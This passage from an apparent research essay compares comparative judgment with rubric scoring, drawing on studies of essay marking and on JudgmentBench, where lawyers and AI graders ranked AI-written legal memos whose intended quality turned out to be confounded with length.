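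Vitello and Bramley checked this with real examiners and GCSE English essays in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017). One group judged pairs that an adaptive program selected, and another judged random pairs. The adaptive scale had a reliability of 0.97. To find out how much of that was inflation, the researchers took some of the essays and had examiners compare each one with every other, so that no program chose the pairs. The figure fell to 0.82. Random pairing gave 0.70 in this first analysis and 0.72 in the final one.

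Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found that scores from adaptive pairing predicted students' other results slightly worse than scores from random pairing. The adaptive scores correlated at 0.51 with another English Language task and 0.58 with English Literature, against 0.57 and 0.61 for the scores from random pairs. Yet adaptive pairing had a reliability coefficient of 0.97, which implies that error accounts for 3 per cent of the spread in scores, while the 0.72 for random pairing implies 28 per cent. If adaptive pairing had really removed that much error, its scores should have predicted the other results much better.

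Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, recounts the dispute that followed and the software team's changes to its algorithm. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of concern about inflated reliability figures. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgment platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper warns that adaptive pairing can greatly increase bias in the scores and that current statistical corrections do not remove it. The bias may affect the order of the pieces as well as the reliability figure.

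The pattern also appears in Kinnear and colleagues' data. Among exercises with fewer than 52 appearances per piece, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Overseers should therefore discount a very high reliability until they know how the program chose the pairs.

### Comparisons built from ordinary marks

Benton and Gallacher suspected that comparative judgment was "a form of multiple marking, with a very simple mark scheme", plus what they call fancy statistics. To test this, they needed comparisons from people who had never compared anything, with the same number of judgments and analysed with the same statistical model.

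The 150 essays that Vitello and Bramley used were suitable for comparing the two methods. They were diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words, which examiners mark out of 40. For an earlier study, 17 examiners had each marked every essay in the ordinary way, and a separate group of 16 had compared random pairs.

For each of those random pairs, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge's real choice with one simulated from a marker's marks. If judge 1 had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the marks that marker 1 had given the same two essays and declared the one with the higher mark the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They used marker 10's marks for judge 10's pairs, and so on for every judge. They then fitted the scores exactly as they would for real comparisons.

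The simulated exercise had the same pairs, number of judgments per essay, and spread of work between people as the real one. But in the real exercise an examiner looked at two essays together and chose one, while in the simulated exercise an examiner had marked each essay separately, without knowing they would later be paired.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Estimated minutes per essay | Correlation with another English Language task | Correlation with English Literature |
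|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive comparisons | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random comparisons | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons simulated from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One marker | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two markers, scaled and averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All 17 markers, averaged | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

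The simulated comparisons did about as well as the real ones, slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". These correlations cover only 121 to 128 students, so the experiment can't rule out a small advantage for real comparisons, but it makes a large one unlikely for this kind of work. If anything, the test put marking at a disadvantage, because the comparative judges had experience of marking the paper and the 17 markers had none.

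Statistical adjustment accounted for part of the benefit. The scaled rows of the table show results after the researchers corrected the marks for each marker's severity and use of the mark range. This scaling closed the whole gap between single marking and adaptive comparisons, and almost half the gap between single marking and random comparisons. Wang and Shah warn that such corrections can go wrong, but this is less of a concern here because each marker scored all 150 essays, which provided plenty of data for the estimates.

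The rest of the benefit came from the number of judgments. In the table, the simulated comparisons drew on about 13 marks per essay but predicted the students' other results no better than two scaled marks did. Averaging the marks of all 17 markers predicted them much better, at 0.66 and 0.74. The four extra markers could not explain so large a difference. More likely, it arose because turning a pair of marks into a win and a loss discards how far apart the two marks were.

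Real comparisons make up for some of this loss by being quick. The software recorded an average of three and a half minutes per comparison, or 1.75 minutes per essay. The researchers calculated that marking this essay took about seven minutes, four times as long, but they had only a questionnaire in which examiners estimated their combined time on two questions. A judge therefore makes one comparison in three and a half minutes, while the simulation needed two full markings, or about 14 minutes, to match it.

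Each comparison was quick, but each essay appeared in more than 13 of them, which took about 24 minutes in total. That is slightly longer than triple marking, and the results had roughly the predictive value of double marking. Benton and Gallacher judge double marking with scaling to be more efficient. Ofqual's study slightly favored comparison, and neither study timed its markers directly, so the evidence on efficiency is weak. Benton and Gallacher suggest that marking could be sped up too, for example by asking examiners for an intuitive score from 1 to 10 and correcting for severity afterwards. Walland and Benton's 2026 trial tests quicker marking methods of this kind.

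The two methods could have matched in predictive value while rewarding different things, so the researchers correlated the scores from random comparisons with the average mark from all 17 markers. The correlation was 0.80. Since the comparisons had a reliability of only 0.72, it could not have exceeded √0.72, or about 0.85, even if the averaged marks had been free of error and both methods had measured exactly the same thing. The correlation was close to that limit, which leaves little room for a difference in what the methods measured.

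The researchers also looked at essay length, because a hurried comparative judge might choose the longer essay. Very short essays scored below average under both methods, and very long ones scored no higher than those of average length. The relationship between length and score was much the same for comparisons, the average mark and the principal examiner's marks. However, all the comparative judges were experienced markers, and less experienced judges might rely more on length.

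### Does each judgment improve as well?

Other evidence suggests that comparison can improve individual judgments, at least for people without training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, Henkel and Hills (2023) recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. In one experiment, about 40 of them read short passages, each with a question about the text. Some participants decided whether a single answer was correct, while others decided which of two answers was more correct. Accuracy was 73 per cent for single answers and 86 per cent for pairs. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for single answers and 0.80 for pairs.

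In the other experiment, about 250 workers listened to recordings of children reading stories aloud and judged how natural and expressive the reading was. Agreement was 0.70 among workers who used a rubric to put each recording into one of two categories, and 0.78 among those who chose the better of two recordings. Pooling judgments cannot explain these gains, because the figures measure agreement between individual workers.

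However, part of the gain in the reading comprehension task comes from its design. Every pair contained one correct answer and one wrong one, so a worker who recognised either could get the pair right. Thurstone's model can be used to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a worker's impressions of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the worker accepts any answer above the midpoint. Accuracy of 73 per cent on single answers then puts the centres of the curves 1.23 standard deviations apart. Choosing the better of two answers with the same impressions gives an accuracy of Φ(1.23/√2), or 81 per cent. By this estimate, about 8 of the 13 percentage points would have appeared even if seeing the answers together had not improved anyone's judgment. The other 5 may be a real improvement, or may reflect differences between the two groups of workers, who were not assigned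 fully at random.

The conflict with Benton and Gallacher's result may be due to who was judging. The workers had little or no training, like the school students in the peer assessment experiment that Jones cites. For such judges, a second piece of work supplies a standard they otherwise lack. Experienced examiners already have a standard from their training and the mark scheme, so a second essay helps them less. The material differed too, since the workers judged short recordings and answers of a few words, whereas the examiners had to keep one 500-word essay in mind while reading another.

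If that explanation is right, an overseer with untrained judges and short outputs can expect more consistent verdicts from comparison. With experts who share a well-made rubric, most of the available improvement comes from adding judges and correcting for their severity, which is possible with either method.

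## Which method comes closer to the quality that matters?

Judges can agree on the wrong thing, so a reliable method may still not be valid. Deciding which method is more valid requires a definition of quality. In rubric scoring, the rubric's author writes that definition before anyone reads the outputs, whereas in comparative judgment the judges supply it as they choose between outputs.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

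Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues in detail against fixing the criteria in advance. Sadler talked with university teachers about the problems they had using rubrics to grade essays, designs and other open-ended work. Teachers sometimes found a piece brilliant as a whole although it was not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it did well on each. In some cases they could name a quality missing from the rubric that explained the difference. A marker who follows the rubric strictly can't reward that quality, because publishing a list of criteria amounts to promising students that nothing else counts.

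Such gaps are hard to avoid. A typical essay rubric has 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler gathered more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Whichever criteria the rubric's author picks, some essays will have important strengths or faults that they don't cover. Experts may also recognise some qualities that nobody can put into words.

Adding up the marks causes further trouble because a high mark on one criterion makes up for a low mark on another. Sadler argues that polish should earn nothing if a piece barely addresses the task, yet an additive rubric gives credit for it. Adding separate marks also fails to capture how two qualities together may matter more or less than they do separately. A missing citation, for instance, may be trivial when a memo's argument is standard but serious when the argument is novel. Rubric writers can fix some of this, as in Harvey's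 takeover task, which prevents trade-offs by requiring a memo to meet all 57 criteria.

According to Sadler, markers often adjust their marks on separate criteria until the total matches their overall impression. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites a think-aloud study in which geography examiners also reconsidered earlier decisions once they saw the total. A score reached this way is really a holistic judgment, and its breakdown by criterion could mislead anyone who uses it to find faults.

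Sadler suggests a test that an overseer could apply to any rubric. The overseer tries to find or write a piece that is undoubtedly outstanding but does not excel on every criterion, then tries to find one that is strong on every criterion but is not good. The harder it is to find either, the better the rubric covers quality.

Sadler gives no figures for how often these problems occur. Sadler also tends to trust the overall impression when it conflicts with the rubric total, though the impression may be wrong. Sadler accepts that holistic marking has serious weaknesses, such as standards that drift and markers who are influenced by the previous piece. The argument is for holistic judgment in general, so it supports giving each piece a single overall mark as much as it supports comparing pieces.

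### What written criteria are good for

Sadler also explains why universities adopted rubrics. With written criteria, students know what to aim for, all of them must meet the same requirements, and the marker can show how a grade was reached. A student's grade also doesn't depend on who else took the course. Written criteria help overseers in similar ways. A law firm can write down the criterion "identifies every clause that a change of ownership would trigger" before seeing any memo, and a colleague who disagrees can challenge it. A lawyer who decides what matters only after reading a fluent memo is easier to persuade.

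Research on expert decisions gives some support to adding up scores on separate criteria. Sadler reports that formulas have matched or beaten expert judges in some settings, though experts have consistently done better in others. In some cases, replacing a formula's weights with equal or even random ones made it only slightly less accurate. Researchers could measure this because they had an outcome to check against, such as a pathology result. Sadler thinks these studies offer little guidance on grading, where no such outcome exists. But the lack of an outcome also means nobody can show that an expert's overall impression is better.

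For some technical work, the criteria cover every aspect of quality, so the critique does not apply. Sadler's example is a method for solving a class of problems, which has to be correct, efficient and robust.

Rubrics also influence which tasks examiners set. Advocates of comparative judgment argue that test designers who don't have to write a rubric can ask questions whose answers they can't predict. Jones considers this a reason to use the method especially in mathematics. The argument carries less weight for creative writing and legal memos, where the questions are already open.

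### Does agreement among experts make a scale valid?

Pollitt argued that a comparative scale is valid because it records what the experts collectively think. If many judges agree that one piece is better, Pollitt asked in 2009, "isn't that the best evidence for validity we could ask for?" On this view, a rubric hinders English teachers because it makes them follow someone else's description of good writing when they should judge from experience.

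Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and find it unclear and inconsistent. If validity comes from expertise, researchers need to say who counts as an expert, and they rarely do. In some studies, school students' rankings correlated well with those of experts, so it is unclear what the expertise contributed. Analysts sometimes remove judges who disagree with the rest, even though those judges belong to the group whose collective view is supposed to define quality. Kelly and colleagues also object that Pollitt used psychological theory to justify the method and then called Thurstone's theory unnecessary because the method works in practice.

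In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for changing exams, but deny that they ever relied on it. One study that Kelly and colleagues cited against them was a randomised trial that measured results with both comparative judgment and a standard test. Jones and Inglis say they would have had no reason to run such a study if they had thought comparative judgment was automatically valid.

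In a separate reply, Jones concedes that researchers should be clearer about who counts as an expert. Jones also opposes removing judges who disagree, except in rare cases where they seem to have judged carelessly or in bad faith. The school students usually make many times more comparisons than experts, which compensates for their less reliable judgments.

That reply explains how students can match experts when both groups have a similar idea of quality, but making more comparisons can't give judges an idea of quality they lack. Jones and Inglis describe studies in which postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared pieces of mathematical work. Their judgments were unreliable, and their scores correlated only modestly with those of research mathematicians.

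Studies have tested whether comparative judgment scores track the intended skill or a different one. In one study of secondary students' mathematics, mathematics grades predicted the scores but English grades did not, so the judges were probably not just rewarding good writing. Among primary school children, however, both numeracy and writing skill predicted the scores.

Kelly and colleagues are right that agreement among experts does not establish validity, and Jones and Inglis are right that researchers can test for it. The results of each test apply only to the kind of work and judges involved, so good results in mathematics are weak evidence of validity for legal memos. Jones acknowledges that advocates of comparative judgment, Jones included, have written most of the research on it.

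### What judges say they look for

Comparative judgment produces a scale but doesn't record the judges' reasons, so researchers have asked for them. Lesterhuis (2018), in *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, studied the notes Flemish teachers wrote to explain their choices, and 93.5 per cent of the comments concerned relevant aspects of writing. Most were about argument and organisation, but together they addressed every part of the skill the researchers wanted to assess.

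*Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022) distinguishes four types of judge. All four focused mainly on argument and organisation. One type looked at little else, another considered a broad range of features, a third paid extra attention to sources, and the fourth to language. The researchers conclude that a mixed panel gives the most valid scores because it covers more of what makes a text good. Van Daal and colleagues (2019) also see judges' freedom to use different criteria as a strength.

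That is true only if each type of judge's opinion should count. The mix of judges also determines how much each quality counts. A panel with more language-focused judges may rank the same texts differently, and the scores will not show why.

Judges may also give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* therefore combined an experiment with observation of the judges and a survey. The judges attended mostly to relevant features, but handwriting and missing answers somewhat influenced their decisions.

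Researchers can avoid relying on stated reasons by recording features of the work and checking which ones predict the scores. Jones describes a study of mathematics answers in which the amount written and the use of numbers and graphics predicted the scores, while the use of letters and real-world examples did not. The finding about length is hard to interpret because a longer answer may contain more mathematics or only more words.

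### How closely the two methods agree

Many studies test comparative judgment by correlating its scores with rubric scores for the same work. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reports two new experiments on second-language essays and reviews earlier studies, including those by Şahin (2021), Steedle and Ferrara (2016), and Sims and colleagues (2020), and a series that Heldsinger and Humphry began in 2010.

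| Study | Work | Reliability of comparisons | Correlation with rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şahin | 35 second-language texts | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Steedle and Ferrara | American high school essays | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, one topic | 48 second-language essays | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, five topics | 50 second-language essays | 0.82 | 0.68 |
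| Sims and colleagues | 60 second-language essays | about 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Heldsinger and Humphry | School essays of several kinds | above 0.95 | 0.90 or higher |

These correlations, like reliability, depend on how much the essays in each set vary in quality, which probably explains part of the spread. Suppose both methods measure the same quality, each with an error variance of 1. If the essays' true quality has a variance of 9, the two sets of scores will correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. If the essays are more alike, with a variance of 2, the correlation falls to 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, although neither method has become less accurate.

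This may have happened in the two new experiments. The essays averaged about 600 words and came from learners of fairly similar ability, whereas earlier second-language studies used shorter texts from learners whose ability varied widely. Topic variety seems not to have mattered, since the correlation was almost the same with five topics as with one.

In the study by Sims and colleagues, the same people made the comparisons and gave the rubric scores, so any personal preferences could influence both and raise the correlation between the two.

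Even so, random error and the similarity of the essays may not explain all of the disagreement. In the one-topic experiment, the comparisons had a reliability of 0.82 and the rubric scores 0.94, so two methods that measured the same thing could correlate at up to √(0.82 × 0.94), or 0.88. The real limit is somewhat lower because the 0.94 comes from a larger and more varied set of essays, but the observed correlation of 0.67 is still well below it. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the correlation is based on only 38 essays. The rest suggests that the two groups of judges valued somewhat different things.

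The researchers looked for those differences in essays on which the methods disagreed sharply. In the comparisons, one essay with a middling rubric grade came third from the top out of 50, while another with a higher rubric grade came 11th from the bottom. Both used accurate language, and their arguments had strengths and weaknesses. The researchers could not tell why the comparative judges had placed them so far apart.

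### Looking for an independent check

A correlation between the two methods cannot show which one is right. If they correlate at 0.67, the comparative judges may have missed faults that the rubric scorers caught, or the rubric may have left out strengths that the judges recognised. Even a correlation of 0.95 could mean that both methods reward the same irrelevant feature. Rubric scores contain errors too, although researchers in language assessment often call them the gold standard by convention.

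Pinot de Moira, Wheadon and Christodoulou (2022) found that comparative judgment classified pieces of writing more accurately than rubric scoring, and more consistently even when three markers applied the rubric. They measured accuracy by how often individual judgments matched what a text's "definitive" score would predict. This tests how well a method's judgments agree with one another, so a method could do well while measuring the wrong quality.

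When exam boards use comparisons to find out which of two exams was harder, they can check the result against a statistical estimate of the difference in difficulty. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, the estimate from judges' comparisons of students' scripts was close to the statistical one in mathematics but not in science. The researchers suggest that the content of the science exams or the particular judges may have been responsible.

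Han (2021), in *Analytic rubric scoring versus comparative judgment*, had the same 40 student interpreters use both methods to judge 40 recordings of students interpreting between English and Chinese. They first compared recordings in pairs, and three weeks later scored them for completeness, fluency and quality of language. Han correlated the results with the marks from the exam in which the recordings were made. The average correlation was 0.86 for the rubric and 0.79 for comparison.

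Random error explains part of that difference. Half the judges were undergraduates and half were more experienced postgraduates. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.97 in both language directions when they used the rubric, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 when they compared recordings. The extra error in the comparisons would by itself lower the average from 0.86 to about 0.82, which is roughly half the gap.

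Han suggests that recordings are harder to compare than essays because a judge has to remember the first performance while listening to the second. The judges' explanations of their choices suggest another possible cause. They mentioned fluency and completeness most often, but they mentioned a confident and pleasant voice 18 times and accuracy only 16. The rubric had no criterion for voice. Listeners may well appreciate a confident voice, but those who don't know the original language depend on the interpreter's accuracy. Han also notes that earlier studies, including Steedle and Ferrara's, found the opposite, with comparative scores correlating more closely with an outside measure than rubric scores did.

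Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested individual decisions instead of whole scales. Gill reused 20 data sets from Cambridge trials in which examiners had decided which exam scripts were better. For each pair of scripts, Gill checked whether the examiners' decision or the original marks agreed better with the students' marks on other parts of the same qualification. The original marks agreed better in 16 of the 20 sets. In one set from a GCSE English Language paper, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for comparisons. Some of the sets share scripts and judges, so 16 out of 20 overstates the evidence, but marks also did better on six of the eight exams.

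Gill and Bramley found earlier that examiners were better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. Those examiners had no mark scheme for their absolute judgments. Gill thinks this may explain why the new result differs, since a mark scheme gives markers something fixed to compare each script with. The new result also fits Benton and Gallacher's view that comparative judgment works because it collects many quick decisions.

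Gill's check may favour marks, however, because examiners had also used mark schemes on the students' other papers. Anything that mark schemes generally reward would raise the correlation for marks, whether or not it is part of quality. Gill accepts that comparisons may reward different skills, and proposes testing whether comparisons on one paper predict comparisons on another better than marks do. If they do, the two methods measure different things, and someone still has to decide which matters. An overseer can get more direct evidence by checking how often each method correctly ranks pairs with a known order, such as a sound memo and a copy with errors added.

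## What happened when experts used both methods on AI outputs?

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had a language model write versions of legal documents that were meant to differ in quality. They then measured how often lawyers' verdicts under each method matched the intended order.

### Three versions of every memo

The researchers gave Harvey's 30 legal tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Fourteen tasks concern litigation and sixteen concern transactions such as mergers. Each prompt included a quality profile covering analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers set all six qualities to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level, so the results do not depend on one unusually good response.

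A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality and found this one realistic. As a further check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared versions from neighbouring levels, preferring excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. The levels therefore seem to differ on average but overlap. If so, even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the intended order.

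Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other forty came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Each lawyer used one method per task, alternating between rubric scoring and comparison. For each task, the lawyer saw three versions, one from each level, and either scored each with a rubric or compared all three pairs. The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

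In this design, everyone who scored a task scored all three versions, so differences in the scorers' severity cannot explain the results. This removes one of comparative judgment's usual advantages.

| Measure | Comparative judgment | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
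| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The researchers calculated the first row for rubric scoring by checking which of two versions had the higher score, counting equal scores as half right. Guessing would give 50 per cent in that row and a correlation of zero in the next. On single judgments, comparison beat rubric scoring by 12.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

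### How a modest edge becomes a correlation of 0.9

The first two rows of the table describe the same judgments, but the gap looks far larger in the second row. To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the judgments on each task, using the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and a simple average for rubric scores. They then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order.

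With three items and no ties, this correlation can take only four values. It is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring items are swapped, −0.5 if the best or worst item has moved to the opposite end, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 means the pooled comparisons ranked the items in the intended order on most tasks.

Pooling can achieve this even if individual lawyers are often wrong. Suppose 17 lawyers judge independently. If each has a 66.9 per cent chance of picking the intended version, a majority will pick it about 93 per cent of the time. If each has a 54.2 per cent chance, a majority will pick it only about 64 per cent of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from about 13 points to 29. The gap is wider still when expressed as a correlation, because that scale runs from −1 to 1. Being right 93 per cent of the time corresponds to about 0.86, and 64 per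 cent to about 0.28.

It seems reasonable to assume that the lawyers chose independently. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed 55.3 per cent of the time, close to the 55.7 per cent expected if each chose independently with 66.9 per cent accuracy.

In a talk about the study, Yang pointed out that with enough judges, the correlation would approach 1 even if each judge were right only 51 per cent of the time. The 0.908 correlation thus depends on the size of the panel. It also describes a ranking of levels, since different lawyers usually saw different versions. That makes it relevant to someone who wants to know which of two models writes better memos and can assemble a panel. The 66.9 per cent figure is more relevant to an overseer who asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts.

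Pooling rubric scores helps only if scorers using the rubric tend to give better versions more points. If all three levels get the same points on average, adding scorers only makes those averages more precise. The pooled scores put two levels in the intended order on 53 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on which two were compared, and none of these figures is distinguishable from guessing.

### Why the rubric scores barely separated the versions

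The lawyers' scores were spread widely over the available range, so the explanation is not that the rubrics were too easy and every version scored near the top.

The researchers compared the points that versions from different levels received on the same criterion, excluding penalties. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties.

| Levels compared | Higher level got more points | Equal | Higher level got fewer points |
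|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

On a rubric with 20 such criteria, an excellent and an intermediate version would tie on about 15, and the excellent one would lead on about three and trail on about two. Its net lead would be less than one criterion, which a lawyer's misreading of a passage or different weights on the criteria could easily erase.

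The ties probably arise because many criteria give points for a specific detail. One task is to identify the important facts in a deposition transcript, and its rubric gives points for mentioning particular phrases. The same model wrote all three versions from the same source passages, so it may have found or missed the same phrases at every quality setting. The prompts called for more depth and nuance, which such criteria do not measure. Yang and colleagues found that 67 of the 84 criteria in five rubrics did match one of the six qualities in the prompts, but mostly completeness. Some rubrics were also very short. Seven of the 30 had six or fewer criteria, and one had only two.

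The result therefore applies to these rubrics, which Harvey's experts had written for a different purpose, to check whether a response covered what a lawyer would need. A rubric with criteria for depth and judgment might have separated the versions better. Yang accepts that a full answer would require comparing the best possible rubrics with preferences.

The study also cannot show why lawyers did better with comparisons. They may have benefited from seeing two versions together, or from being free to respond to qualities the rubric left out.

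### What happened when the worse memo was longer

The comparative judgment result also has a weakness, because the better versions were longer on average in all 30 tasks. The typical excellent version was about twice as long as the intermediate one. Always picking the longer version would have matched the intended order in 99.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 66.9 per cent for the lawyers' judgments.

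A larger difference in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the intended version. They chose it 64.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7 per cent of the time in the quarter with the largest. Length could still have influenced their choices, because the lawyers might have responded to which memo was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was.

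The researchers therefore reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent version from a pair that a lawyer had already judged and had the model write a new good or intermediate version, which was longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate memo had about 3,000. They did not change the quality settings. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons.

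| Comparison | Number | Excellent version chosen, original lengths | Excellent version chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers chose the supposedly worse memo more often than the better one.

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original advantage came from length. They split the excellent version's lead over 50 per cent into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* and leaves *Q* alone:

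original = 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

reversed = 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Half the difference between the two results gives *L* = 13.3 points. Their average, less 50, gives *Q* = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points, or about 66 per cent. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent version 57.0 per cent of the time if neither version had a length advantage. The estimate is imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part. The confidence interval for the share that remains after removing length is 6 to 57 per cent.

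The model is based on the assumption that lengthening a memo does not otherwise change its quality, but this may be wrong. If the extra words contained useful analysis that narrowed the real quality gap by 5 points, the length effect would be (26.6 − 5)/2, or 10.8 points, and the quality effect in the original pairs would be 9.5. If the extra words were padding that widened the gap by 5 points, the length effect would rise to 15.8 and the quality effect would fall to 4.5. The calculation also does not show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover issues that a client needs to know about, which would make it reasonable to prefer.

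Pooling lawyers' judgements would also help less at 57.0 per cent accuracy. A majority vote of 17 would be right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent at the original accuracy.

Lawyers have not scored the lengthened memos against the rubrics. The 54.2 per cent for rubrics might also change if they did, because a longer memo has more chances to meet criteria about completeness and more chances to incur penalties. The adjusted 57.0 per cent for comparison is therefore not enough to show that its advantage over rubrics has almost vanished. Without rubric scores for the lengthened memos, nobody knows how much of the 12.7-point gap between the methods comes from length.

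The results by experience raise a further doubt about the intended order. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended version in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, and their rubric scores matched the intended order 50.6 per cent of the time. The fourteen lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended version in 74.3 per cent of comparisons. If the order reflected what makes a good memo, the most senior lawyers should have recovered it at least as well as the juniors. The gap could arise if the senior lawyers were less impressed by length or saw less real difference between the versions, but seven people are too few to establish a pattern.

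### AI graders on the same memos

The researchers also gave the memos to eight AI graders, and all of them matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4 matched that order in 59.9 per cent of its comparisons and 42.7 per cent of its rubric judgments. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0 and 46.5 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 came far closer to the intended order than the lawyers did, but this does not show that it is the better judge, because the intended winner was nearly always the longer memo and the AI graders did not take part in the length test. Surface features such as word count and number of headings predicted the choices of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini better than those of the lawyers (0.75 versus 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The score for the full GPT-5.4 was only 0.57, so AI graders differ in how well these features predict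 their choices.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when researchers added an irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone, to a response, 35 per cent of AI graders' pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9 per cent of their absolute scores.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing, and its deductions explain much of this. Its average positive points rose with the intended quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent versions came last. Without the deductions, the pooled scores ranked excellent above intermediate on 83 per cent of tasks instead of 37. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores raised that figure only from 57 to 63 per cent.

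The grader may have counted harmless passages as faults, or the longer memos may really have contained more mistakes. If the longer memos did contain more mistakes, the rubric was detecting problems an overseer would want to know about, and it failed to recover the intended order partly because that order was flawed.

Real memos also tend to be better in some respects and worse in others, whereas the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model write memos with this kind of mix, such as thorough but imprecise ones. No lawyers judged these memos. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 58 per cent of comparisons and 45 per cent of rubric judgments, about the same gap as before.

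### The same experts, the same paintings

In JudgmentBench, lawyers used a detailed rubric for one method and an overall impression for the other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same criteria for both methods. Their experts judged 150 Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs, but every expert used both methods on the same works.

Five specialists judged 50 paintings in each of three genres. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, with reference paintings to illustrate the levels. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs on the same five qualities and could declare a tie.

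The rankings from comparisons agreed with each other more closely than the rankings from ratings did. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where criteria are hardest to put into words.

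These rankings required very different amounts of work, however. Each expert rated each painting once on each quality, but saw it in about 24 comparisons. The fifteen experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. Two experts' rankings correlated at 0.739 on average when based on comparisons and at 0.621 when based on ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of two experts would raise the correlation for ratings from 0.621 to 2 × 0.621/1.621, or about 0.77. Two experts could produce those ratings in about an hour in total, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons.

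In a fairer test of the judgments themselves, Zhao and colleagues used each expert's ratings to infer which painting in each of the 612 pairs the expert thought was better. All five experts agreed on 42.4 per cent of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7 per cent when their preferences were inferred from ratings. After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.373 for direct comparison and 0.306 for ratings.

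Two features of the design favoured comparison. The experts always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them. A five-point scale also hides small differences, because an expert who slightly prefers one of two good paintings may give both a 4. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

### Translations, one at a time and side by side

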